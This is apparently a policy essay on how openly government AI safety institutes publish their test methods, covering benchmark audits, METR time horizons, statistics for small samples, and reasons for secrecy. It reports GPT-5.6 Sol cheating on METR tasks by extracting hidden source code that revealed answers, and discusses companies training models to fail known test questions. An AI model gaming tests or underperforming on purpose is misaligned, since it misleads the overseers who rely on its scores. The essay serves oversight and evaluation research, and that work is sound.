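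The institute's summary names only two of the seven models tested, so readers cannot identify the models used in 44 of the runs. It describes the worst behaviour but does not include the full transcripts, though a separate technical report has more detail. Outsiders also could not repeat the test exactly, because the companies do not sell these models with the filters switched off. Some government tests therefore could not be replicated exactly even if the institutes published their full methods.

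After the incident, UK AISI explained how quickly it had stopped the tests, whom it had warned and what it would change, and it planned an independent review by METR. It deserves some credit for publishing this, but it could hardly have kept the incident secret, since it had to tell GitHub and the people the agents had contacted.

The table compares the UK's open tools with the Trends Report and the summary of the incident.

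| Layer | Inspect, Inspect Evals and the Playbook | Trends Report | Incident Report summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software framework | Open | Partly open | In outline |
| Description of tasks | Yes, for public benchmarks | Yes, without high-risk details | In outline |
| Test items | Public benchmarks only | Mostly withheld | No |
| Elicitation settings | Standard settings and general advice | For some results | Internet access and filters, but no full prompts |
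| Scoring rules and graders | Yes, for public benchmarks | In outline | How staff searched the records |
| Transcripts | Tools for recording and reading them | No | Descriptions of the worst behaviour |
| Results with uncertainty | Not applicable | Combined scores with margins of error, but no names | Counts for two named models |
| Rule for concluding | No | No | No |
| What happened afterwards | Not applicable | In general terms | Yes |

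### The United States and Singapore

CAISI has published more testing advice than test results. NIST's guidance on automated tests, AI 800-2, became a main source for the international network's own document. CAISI also wrote a paper with UK AISI on how to analyse transcripts and has produced a template for reporting test results. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced an earlier list of practices the network's members had agreed on and questions they had not settled.

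Its named results include the two joint tests of 2024 and a joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026, which found that the model trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks. Unlike an unreleased American model, Kimi K3 has public weights, so outsiders can download it and run their own tests even if they cannot reproduce the government's. CAISI has since stopped publishing its research, and if that lasts, its reporting template will mostly be useful to others.

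Singapore's best-known contribution is Moonshot, an open testing tool similar to Inspect that comes with many public benchmarks. Singapore has also published a starter kit for organisations testing products built on language models. It includes advice on how many times to repeat a task and when to trust an AI grader. Companies and charities can use both to run their own tests, but they cannot use them, or Inspect, to find out how a government institute reached a particular finding.

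The institutes also disclose some of their work through their network's joint exercises. In 2025 Singapore led an exercise that tested, in nine languages, whether AI agents leak sensitive information or help with fraud, and Britain led one on cybersecurity. The organisers were more interested in problems with the tests than in the models' scores, since few people had much experience of testing agents. Such exercises let institutes discuss their mistakes in public without embarrassing a company.

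### What the network asks testers to record

The best-practice document that the network completed in July 2026 covers most of the layers. It recommends that testers state what they want to measure before they begin, record every change to the prompts or settings, check AI graders against human marks, and report margins of error. It also recommends keeping full transcripts of both the model and the grader, along with the exact versions of the model and the code.

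The network also wants testers to split their tasks. They should experiment on a handful, use 70 to 80% to improve their prompts, and save the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score, though the network stresses that these percentages are only a rule of thumb. Otherwise testers may tune the prompts to those particular tasks, which makes the model look better than it is. But a test with 100 tasks might then have only 25 left for the final score. If the model got 80% of those right, the 95% margin of error would be about 16 percentage points either way. An outsider who saw "100 tasks" in a summary could easily overestimate the result's precision.

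This advice is good, but it is mostly about which records testers should keep. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science does not require an institute to publish its transcripts or its records of discarded settings, so an institute could follow the whole document and publish only a single number.

The document also has a narrow scope. It covers automated tests of models, mostly ones that somebody else has written. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, most tests of agents, and studies of whether AI helps people do dangerous things, although these methods produce many of UK AISI's most important findings. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so the network offers no rule for concluding that a model is dangerous.

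In its glossary, the network calls preregistration best practice and describes it as agreeing on the experiments and on draft reports before testers start work on the model. An institute could write down its danger threshold at that stage, keep it secret until the test was over, and then publish it with the results, so that outsiders could see that nobody had changed it in the meantime.

Canada's institute has gone further than the network on publication. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian industry ministry, it lists what testers should disclose at a minimum:

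- the purpose of the test and the kind of use it is meant to represent
- what they measured and how
- which model they tested, and with what settings
- the limits of the result, including statistical uncertainty
- any conflict of interest, such as a relationship with the developer

The Canadian institute gives an example of why uncertainty belongs on the list. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. If another model scores 87, the difference could easily be due to chance.

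By this standard, the Trends Report covers purpose and limits well, and method fairly well. It falls short on the model and its settings because it names no models. The Canadian guidance came later and is not binding, so UK AISI broke no rule. But the two institutes belong to the same network, and UK AISI's main public report leaves out information that the Canadian institute regards as a minimum.

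Testers may keep a dataset secret because it is dangerous or to prevent contamination, which happens when test material gets into a model's training data and inflates its score. Canada wants testers who withhold a dataset to explain how they built and checked it, and perhaps publish some invented examples. UK AISI could do this for its biology questions without revealing any of them, although invented examples would not help anyone find errors in the real ones.

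ISED also separates three audiences. The public would get the least detail, and developers would get the detailed findings they need to fix their models. A middle group of trusted bodies, such as governments, testing networks and independent oversight bodies, could see sensitive material under suitable controls. A board with civil society members might qualify as an oversight body, and its members could then examine test items and transcripts that the institute was unwilling to publish.

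## What can outsiders find out once a test method is public?

The case for open methods rests on the claim that people who did not build a test will find mistakes in it or learn something that changes what its score means. Across several recent cases, outsiders found a good deal, but the owners of two well-known tests found some of the worst mistakes themselves, and one of those tests was almost entirely private.

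### Faults in published benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, used to compare models. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. The team included researchers from Oxford and UK AISI.

They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and cut these to 2,189 by searching for keywords. A language model screened out most of the rest, leaving 522. A team of 29 experts then read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, a reviewer answered a standard set of questions about its definitions, tasks, scoring and claims. They found that:

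- 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were of contested ideas such as "harmlessness".
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
- At least 27% chose some or all of their tasks because the data were easy to get. (The paper's figures for this do not quite agree with each other.)
- Only 16% reported margins of error or used statistical tests to compare models.
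- 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to.

Tasks chosen for convenience can mislead in ways that are easy to miss. Some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score is weak evidence of how well it handles larger numbers.

The reviewers could spot most of these faults by reading, without running a model. But they needed the authors' account of how they had defined, chosen and scored the tasks.

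The percentages are approximate because most papers had one main reviewer, and when a second person reviewed 46 of them, the two agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review and secret government tests, which may be better or worse than the academic ones.

### Two audits by the owners

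SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. A model reads a bug description and changes the code, and it passes if the new code meets a set of automatic checks that the model cannot see. OpenAI created the set in August 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 problems from an older benchmark, three to a problem, and removing the faulty ones. Many developers then used it to report their models' progress.

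By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wondered whether the models or the problems were limiting progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

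The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the checks required details that a correct solution did not need. One set of checks required a function named "get_annotation", which the description did not mention, so a model that fixed the bug with a function of another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the checks tested for things the description had left out. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

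Those 82 problems are 16.4% of the full set. A model that failed only these would score 83.6%, barely above the best score at the time, 80.9%. The highest achievable score is uncertain, because models can pass some faulty problems through a lucky guess or having seen the solution in training, and the other 362 problems may have faults too. Still, it would have been badly wrong to conclude from the 80.9% score that models failed a fifth of ordinary programming problems.

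OpenAI built the set, so it could find these faults without public access, but public access lets other people check its audit. OpenAI has an interest in the result because the benchmark ranks its models against its competitors', but it named several of the faulty problems, so anyone can look them up and read the checks.

FrontierMath is a harder case for supporters of openness. It contains hundreds of very difficult mathematics problems, and its owner, the research organisation Epoch AI, has made only twelve of them public. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch then had people check, and the change log in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) records 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, or 42% of the original 350.

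According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), all scores rose after the correction, but the rankings stayed similar. The errors had therefore understated every model's mathematical ability but had little effect on comparisons between models. Epoch had already noticed two faulty problems while testing OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models and raised the scores of five entries as a result, according to its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

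A private test can get a thorough audit if its owner is willing to look. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted these problems, and 42% still needed attention. That is a good reason for somebody to audit the institutes' private tests and publish the error rate, even if the questions stay secret, because otherwise people will keep quoting the old scores.

Without publishing the problems, Epoch also addressed the suspicion that OpenAI had trained a model on them. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* disclosed that the company could see 28 of the 48 private problems in the hardest group. Epoch withheld the other 20. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 and 10 of the 20. One would expect the opposite pattern if OpenAI had trained the model on the problems it could see.

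### What happens when people rebuild a test

Inspect Evals, an open collection of tests that run on UK AISI's Inspect software, is a more ordinary example of outside checking. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes eight months of maintaining the collection, which by then held more than 70 tests.

Volunteers do much of the work, in groups of five to ten engineers over five weeks. Each engineer rebuilds a published test, and a manager and another volunteer check the result. The volunteers run a leading model on part of the rebuilt test and compare its score with the one in the original paper. If the scores differ by more than 5%, they investigate.

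Such differences are fairly common, and an outsider may be unable to reproduce a score even when the paper and its code are both public. Authors often leave out exact settings, such as the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary between attempts. Some of the original code also has bugs. The maintainers read the records of test runs by hand to make sure that models are failing because the tasks are hard and not because a tool is broken, which can make a capable model look harmless.

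Computing costs also limit the checking, so volunteers often run only 10–20% of a test, or as much as $100 will buy. If that comes to 100 questions and the model's true score is 80%, chance alone will push the result more than five points off about one time in five. The volunteers would then investigate a good copy of the test. Chance would also sometimes lead them to pass a bad one.

Abbas and colleagues also explain why answers to individual questions are worth publishing. Suppose two models take the same 100 questions and score 80 and 74. An outsider who sees only the totals can estimate the six-point gap with a margin of error of about 12 points either way. Suppose the full answers show that the models differed on just eight questions, with the first model right on seven and the second on one. Applying the usual standard error formula to the question-by-question differences then gives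 a margin of about five points, so the outsider can say considerably more about which model is better.

### One model with three time horizons

METR, the non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, summarises a model's skill at software tasks in a single number. Its "50% time horizon" is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which it expects the model to succeed half the time. To calculate it, METR gives the model about 230 tasks, usually with around eight attempts at each, and fits this curve to the results:

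chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. If β is 1, the chance of success on a task twice as long as the horizon is one in three.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR could count such an attempt as a failure, exclude it, or count it as a success, and the choice greatly changed the result.

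| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | None reported |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the first figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's and converts the last to nearly seven working weeks. A company could have advertised any of the three figures without lying, so readers need to know the rule to interpret the number.

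Counting cheating as failure measures what the model can do by permitted means, while counting it as success measures whether the model can satisfy the grader by any means. Somebody guarding a computer network might care more about the second. When METR left the cheating attempts out, it had no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, partly from the long-term trend and partly from other scores that OpenAI had shared with it. Outsiders have to take METR's word for this. They also have to consider the terms of METR's access, which included a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI's review and approval of the post. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on confidential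 information. It warns readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

METR publishes so much about its calculations that outsiders can also see how fragile they are. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported fixing a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by making the curve too shallow. The correction lowered some of those horizons by up to 20%. When METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon using only its private tasks, the estimate fell from about 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop is due to a handful of tasks on which the model did unusually well.

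A critic used METR's published task data to find another weakness. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had just 14 tasks lasting between one and four hours, the range containing the horizons of the best models of 2025. METR (2026) enlarged the set in January 2026, but disclosed that it had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. In a post on the study's limitations from METR (2026), one of the study's main authors agreed that many people overstate how precise the results are. Small differences between two recent models therefore deserve little weight, though none of this overturns the finding that horizons have grown quickly.

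### From three successes to six

Even two results can tell a reader something useful. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to finish the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had succeeded in 6 of 10.

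It is tempting to conclude that the model had become twice as good. Ten attempts are too few to support that, as anyone can check with a standard formula, the Wilson interval. If p is the observed success rate and n the number of attempts, the 95% interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

A result of 3 successes in 10 is consistent with a true success rate between about 11% and 60%, and 6 in 10 with a rate between about 31% and 83%. The two ranges overlap a great deal.

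Fisher's exact test compares the versions directly. If they were equally good, chance would split the nine successes in twenty attempts at least as unevenly as three and six about 37% of the time (p ≈ 0.37). Researchers usually want this figure below 5% before they call a difference established, so these counts alone do not establish an improvement.

The results don't rule out a difference either. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, the institute would have needed about 40 attempts with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Both calculations assume that every attempt was independent.

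The newer version also completed a second simulated attack, called Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, whereas the earlier version had never completed it. If the earlier version also had ten attempts, Fisher's test gives p ≈ 0.21, which is weak evidence on its own but also suggests that the newer version was better. The number of steps completed in each attempt would be more informative. The newer version probably was stronger, but a careful newspaper would have reported the counts and left out "twice as good".

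Outsiders also need to know which version of a model each tester used. Some people argued that Mythos Preview was hardly better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while others thought it was far ahead. Epoch AI attributed part of the disagreement to some testers having used the early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 also finished the first attack in 3 of 10 attempts in UK AISI's tests, which fits this explanation.

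The institute also published the main limits of the exercise. Its simulated networks had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model. AISI therefore said it could not be sure whether the model could attack a well-defended system. Even readers who know nothing about hacking can notice when a headline leaves that out.

### What outside review costs

Close checking takes a lot of labour. If six engineers review each of 138 problems, that makes 828 reviews. At an hour each, they would take one person about 20 weeks of full-time work, not counting the second team's rechecks. The original review of SWE-bench needed more than 5,000 readings and still missed the faults that the later audit found.

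Computing adds to the cost. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, for each attempt at its simulated attack. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, ten attempts that used the full allowance would cost $5,000, and 40 attempts with each of two versions would cost $40,000. A university department might be able to afford this, but most charities could not.

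Outsiders cannot repeat a test on a model they have no access to, even if they have the money. Mythos Preview was unavailable to the public, and METR tested a special "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol alongside the ordinary one. In such cases, outsiders can check the tasks, the scoring and the arithmetic, but they need the institute to publish the transcripts before they can check what the model did. They could also run the same test on a model they can get, which might expose a broken tool or a task with no solution.

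Published material may also go unexamined. SWE-bench Verified had been public for 18 months, and was widely used, before OpenAI published its audit. Some users may well have noticed individual faulty problems sooner. But the delay is unsurprising, because everyone could benefit from a thorough check and nobody had a particular duty to pay for one.

An institute could deal with this by paying for review as well as permitting it. UK AISI already does so on a small scale by funding the maintenance of Inspect Evals. The foundation Open Philanthropy supported the volunteer groups. One per cent of UK AISI's annual budget is £660,000, enough for several audits of the size that OpenAI carried out. Reviewers who depended on the institute for income might go easy on it, so someone else should choose them.

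### What groups without a laboratory can check

A consumer body or trade union cannot rerun a cyber test, but it can read the test's description. Bean and colleagues wrote an eight-part checklist for people who build benchmarks, and most of it is equally useful to people who read about them. They applied it to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics questions. The set did well on its definition and choice of tasks, but it had no analysis of the models' errors and no questions held back to detect whether models had already seen the answers.

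Adapted for a group with no engineers, and with a few points from the other cases, the questions might be:

- What does the institute say it is measuring, and what does it leave out?
- Where did the tasks come from, and do they resemble what happens to real people?
- How many tasks and attempts does the main result rest on?
- What counted as a success, and did the institute choose that rule before it saw the results?
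- Which version of the model did it test, and were the safety filters on?
- Who paid for the test, who saw the questions in advance, and who could block publication?
- Does the conclusion go further than the test did?

Campaigners can answer some of these questions better than engineers can. A debt charity that reads a test of financial advice may see that none of the imaginary customers is behind on rent. A disability group could notice that every applicant in a test of hiring software has an unbroken work history. Neither group needs to know how the model works, but the institute has to publish the test items, or at least a fair sample.

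Groups can also do some of the arithmetic with free online calculators, which will produce a Wilson interval or run Fisher's test from four numbers. They would need an expert's help to judge whether the testers pushed a model hard enough, but a university statistician or security researcher could probably answer a few specific questions in an afternoon.

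## Which reasons for keeping test methods secret hold up?

An institute might keep part of a test method secret for four main reasons. Publishing it could let companies game the test, help someone cause harm, expose commercial or state secrets, or make companies less willing to hand over their models. Each reason justifies withholding some parts of a method, but not the whole method.

### Models that have seen the test

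A model that met a test's questions and answers in training can score well by remembering them. Suppose it has memorised a share c of the items and can answer a share p of the rest through its own ability. Its score will be:

observed score = c + (1 − c)p

If a model can do 40% of a type of task but has memorised 30% of the test items, it scores 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.58. A reader would conclude that it can do 58% of such tasks, when it can really do 40%. The formula assumes that the model always gets memorised items right and that those items are no easier or harder than the others.

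Testers can use held-out items, which they never publish, to estimate how much of the published test a model has memorised. The model cannot have memorised the held-out items, so its score on them estimates p, the share of items it can answer without memorisation. If it scores s on the published items, the share of those it has memorised is c = (s − p)/(1 − p). Scores of 58% on the published items and 40% on the held-out items give c = 0.18/0.60, or 30%.

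Testers need many items to detect a small amount of memorising. With 100 published items and 100 held-out ones, the margin of error on the gap between the model's two scores is about 14 percentage points, so a gap of 18 points would be clear. If the model had memorised only 5% of the published items, the gap would be three points, and testers would need about 4,200 items of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting it. UK AISI's private biology set has a few hundred items.

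Real measurements are also less clear-cut than the formula. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which is good evidence that contamination happens. METR found a shorter time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 on private tasks, but this is weaker evidence because a few unusual tasks may explain it.

Epoch's FrontierMath comparison could have missed some memorisation, because the problems that OpenAI could not see were probably easier than those it could. GPT-5.2 Pro did better on the unseen problems, and if the two groups were equally difficult, chance would produce so large a gap only about 3% of the time (Fisher's exact test). Testers can avoid this mismatch by choosing at random which items to hold out.

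Memorised answers make a model look more capable than it is, which causes false alarms in a test of dangerous abilities. An institute has more reason to fear falsely low scores. A company that wanted a reassuring result could train its model to refuse or fail the questions it had seen. If it did this for a share c of the items, the score would fall from p to (1 − c)p, or 28% in the example. The model might still answer the same dangerous questions if they were worded differently.

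No company appears to have been caught deliberately training a model on the questions from a government test. Developers could also do this innocently, by using published questions as examples when they train models to refuse dangerous requests. Either way, the institute would lose its independent check. UK AISI's 2024 rule against publishing its methodology, which mentioned "manipulation", makes sense as a defence against this.

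The rule was too broad, though. Gaming is a reason to withhold the items in current use, their answers, and any marking instructions that give the answers away. A model gains nothing from memorising the software, the number of items or the margin of error. Publishing descriptions of the tasks carries a slight risk, because if an institute announced that it tested for manipulation only in English, a company could improve its model's behaviour only in English. But outsiders should know about a gap that large, and the institute could close it by adding languages.

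An institute can publish its method and a few invented sample questions while keeping the real questions private. It can also replace the questions in stages. With 280 questions, it could retire and publish 70 each year and write 70 new ones, leaving 210 in common for comparing scores between one year and the next. Outsiders could then check the retired questions for mistakes. If the institute chose those at random, their error rate would be a fair estimate of the rate among the rest.

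When a test is too small to divide like this, an institute could instead publish the whole test once it has a replacement. It should mark the files with a unique string of characters so that developers can find them and leave them out of training data, though this works only with developers who want to cooperate.

When an institute tests a model that runs on a company's own computers, it sends the company every private test question. The questions stay private only if the company deletes them or promises not to use them, so the institute should get that promise in writing and tell the public that it has one.

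### What bank stress tests suggest about gaming

Economists have studied secret tests in banking. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, runs an annual stress test that estimates how large banks would fare in a severe recession. The results help determine how much capital each bank must hold to absorb losses. The Fed uses its own models to estimate losses in the hypothetical recession, and a bank that knew the models could take on more of the loans whose losses they underestimate.

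Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, analyse whether a regulator should reveal the models it uses to stress-test banks. Revealing them leads banks to game the test, but secrecy can make banks avoid socially beneficial investments for fear of failing.

Keeping a test secret can deter a bank from lending. Suppose a bank would earn $10 million from lending to small businesses if the loans passed the test, and lose $30 million if they failed. The bank cannot see the test and thinks the loans have a 70% chance of passing. Its expected gain is 0.7 × $10 million − 0.3 × $30 million = −$2 million, so it does not lend.

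The regulator could make the test easier. If the chance of passing rose to 80%, the bank's expected gain would be 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = +2, and it would lend. The regulator could instead tell the bank whether the loans would pass, and the bank would lend whenever the answer was yes.

Leitner and Williams show that an easier test can solve the problem of lost lending. Even then, some disclosure may be best, such as when banks have a large appetite for risk or a shortage of capital would do little damage. One simple policy is a cutoff rule, which roughly means telling banks only which side of a line an investment falls on. The right amount of disclosure depends on the circumstances, so their work is not a general argument for openness, but it does undermine the assumption that secrecy is always the cautious choice.

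The Fed gave only a broad description of its stress test models until 2018, according to *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), a research summary on Duke University's website. In 2019 the Fed began to disclose more about certain equations and to show how the models treat hypothetical loan portfolios, which serve much the same purpose as invented test questions.

In October 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) went much further and asked for comments on its stress test models, how it designs its hypothetical recessions, and the ones it planned to use in 2026. The board approved this six to one, according to GRIP's *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models*. Michelle Bowman, who leads the Fed's supervision of banks, complained of "limited transparency" and the lack of a meaningful appeals process. American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models* reports the worry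 that banks will "game the result" to reduce the capital they must hold.

It is too early to know whether they will. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026) explains that the 2026 test would generally use the previous year's models while the board reviewed the comments. According to *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*, the board also left capital requirements unchanged through 2027, when it may recalculate them with revised models.

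The comparison between bank stress tests and AI testing fails in several ways. Banks cannot refuse a stress test, and a bad result costs them money. Most AI safety institutes can't penalise a developer except through bad publicity, so a secret test is unlikely to scare one away from useful work. That removes most of the harm from secrecy that Leitner and Williams analyse. But they weigh gaming against lost lending and leave out the main benefit of openness in AI testing, which is that outsiders find mistakes.

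The Fed's models also contain no answers for a bank to memorise and nothing that would help a terrorist. An AI institute can explain how a test works without revealing the questions. Partial disclosure is harder for a bank regulator, because banks would like to exploit the model that estimates the losses. Institutes therefore risk less than the Fed by publishing their general methods, but more by publishing their test items.

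### Dangerous test material

Some test material could help someone make a weapon or attack a computer network. The questions may be fairly harmless, but a marking scheme lists what a correct answer must contain, and a transcript of a successful attempt includes the answer. A prompt that gets past a chatbot's safeguards will work for anyone who copies it until the company fixes the weakness.

There is little evidence on how much harm publishing potentially dangerous test questions would do, and nobody can responsibly publish them to find out. Textbooks already answer many questions about laboratory technique, so publishing some of them may do little harm. But if experts are unsure about a question, the institute should keep it secret, because publication can't be undone and withholding a harmless question loses only a little outside scrutiny.

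Chemistry and biology tests may have to stay secret permanently, because the facts in them do not go out of date. The risk of publishing cyber tasks varies more. A practice network built from long-known weaknesses would teach an attacker little. A task that relied on an unfixed flaw in real software would be dangerous at first, but much less so once most users had installed the fix. An institute could therefore publish many cyber tasks after a delay.

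An institute has good reason to withhold the most sensitive items, marking schemes, prompts and transcripts, because publishing them could be dangerous. It can still publish how many questions a test has, who wrote them, how well human experts scored, and how often the AI grader agreed with human markers, since none of this would help an attacker.

Vetted outsiders could check the material that has to stay secret. A body independent of the institute, such as a national academy of science, could nominate reviewers for the government to vet. The reviewers should draw their own random sample of test questions, because an institute that chose the sample could pick its best work. They would answer the questions, compare their answers with the official ones, and mark some of the models' responses without seeing the original marks. They would then publish an error rate and their overall opinion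 of the test.

Checking a sample of the questions would not take very long. If two reviewers each spent an hour on each of 60 questions from a set of 280, the work would take 120 hours. If they found six faulty questions, they could estimate an error rate of 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 20%. That is precise enough to distinguish a reasonably sound test from one as faulty as the original FrontierMath, which had an error rate of 42% in its first three tiers.

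The institute should be able to remove dangerous details from the reviewers' statement, but not change the error rate or opinion it gives. Independent reviewers may be hard to find, since few people know enough about both dangerous biology and AI, and many of those who do will know the institute's staff. Institutes could also review one another's tests. Colleagues from the same international network might be reluctant to criticize each other, but they would already understand the work and might have security clearance.

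Reviewers also need to know that the material they are shown is what the institute used. A cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file, can help with this. Changing a single letter in the file produces a different string, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the string.

Before a test, the institute could publish the hash of a file containing its items, marking scheme and danger threshold. Reviewers could later recompute the hash to check that the file hadn't changed. If the institute hashed the threshold alone, it would have to add random text first. Otherwise an outsider could try every number from 0% to 100% and see which one matched.

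### Company secrets and national security

Companies share some real secrets with the institutes, but fewer than one might expect. Testers mostly learn that an unreleased model exists, roughly when it will launch, how its safeguards work, and where they fail.

Most of these secrets need to be kept only for a limited time. A model's existence stops being secret when the company announces the model, and a weakness matters much less once the company has fixed it. Security researchers commonly give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and institutes could do something similar. Some weaknesses in AI models may be impossible to fix that quickly, so institutes should be able to extend the period, as long as they disclose the extension.

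Commercial confidentiality is therefore usually a reason to delay disclosure, but it would be a poor reason to hide the name of a model that went on sale a year ago. UK AISI's own reason for leaving model names out of its Trends Report concerned the report's purpose, not confidentiality.

The best time to settle what an institute will publish is before the test, when neither side knows the result. Afterwards, a company with an embarrassing result has every reason to discover that the details are confidential. An agreement could say that:

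- the institute will publish the model's name, the date and type of test, and the main results after launch
- the company has a fixed time, perhaps 14 days, to correct factual mistakes and point out secrets
- the institute makes the final decision on what to remove
- the published report marks each removal and gives the reason for it
- the institute will look again at each removal on a stated date

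The third point matters because a right of approval, such as the one OpenAI had over METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, can mislead the public even if no published report is altered. Suppose an institute tests ten models and four do badly. If companies block two of the four bad reports, the public sees eight reports, two of them bad, and concludes that 25% of models have a serious problem when the true figure is 40%.

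Some companies might refuse to sign such an agreement. The institute would then have to choose between testing the model on worse terms and not testing it. Testing it would usually be better for safety, but the institute should publish the terms it accepted, so that readers know who could have blocked the report.

An institute should withhold test details that would expose government secrets. A test might show that a model could break into a particular public system, or it might use what the intelligence agencies know about a hostile group. But "national security" is broad enough that officials can also use it to withhold results that are merely embarrassing. Ministers can publish some of what UK AISI tells them in confidence, as the release of its November letter to Burnham showed.

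A short explanation for each removal would make the label harder to abuse. An attacker would learn little from "Unfixed weakness in a public system, to be reviewed in March", but a journalist or a member of Parliament could ask in April what happened. In the few cases where even the explanation would reveal too much, security-cleared members of a board could check the removal, as they would the withheld results in a register of tests.

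### Losing access to the models

Companies mostly give institutes access to their models voluntarily, so a company that dislikes what an institute publishes could refuse to share its next one, and the institute would then know less about the risks. This worry is reasonable but hard to test, because companies do not have to explain a refusal.

Britain's access to AI models proved fragile in September 2026. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not supplied Mythos 5.1, but said his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

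On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the administration wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

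British ministers spent the following weeks trying to keep their access. Narayan, the AI minister, mentioned talks in New York and at a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan announced the next day that UK AISI was testing the latest models.

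*Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days. That matches the time between the two newspaper reports, but the institute had already been without access to Mythos 5.1 before the first report. Ministers never confirmed that it had lost access to anything else.

The episode is weak evidence for secrecy. The official's stated reason was unrelated to what UK AISI publishes, and an institute that published nothing would presumably have been treated the same way. The institute's August report on its cyber exercise reflected badly on Anthropic's Mythos 5, and Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1 the next month, so a suspicious reader might connect the two. But Anthropic had given the new model to nobody outside the United States, and OpenAI still let the institute test Astra after the same report criticised an OpenAI model.

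Publication may still make companies less cooperative in ways that outsiders cannot see. An annoyed company could hand over a model a week later than usual, leave its safety filters switched on, or take longer to answer questions. An institute could gather evidence of this by publishing a yearly list of the models it requested, which ones it received, and how long before launch each arrived. If companies became less helpful after critical reports, the list would eventually show it. Companies might also be slightly embarrassed to be listed as having refused a request.

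The need for access is no reason for secrecy when a model's weights are public. UK AISI didn't need permission to download Kimi K3, and the same is true of other open models from Chinese developers. The institute can publish whatever it likes about these models, subject to the limits on dangerous material.

### Whether the law should guarantee access

If a company had to supply its models by law, an institute could publish a critical report without fear of losing access to the next model. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of legal powers of access as one of ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release or action when the company and the institute disagree about safety.

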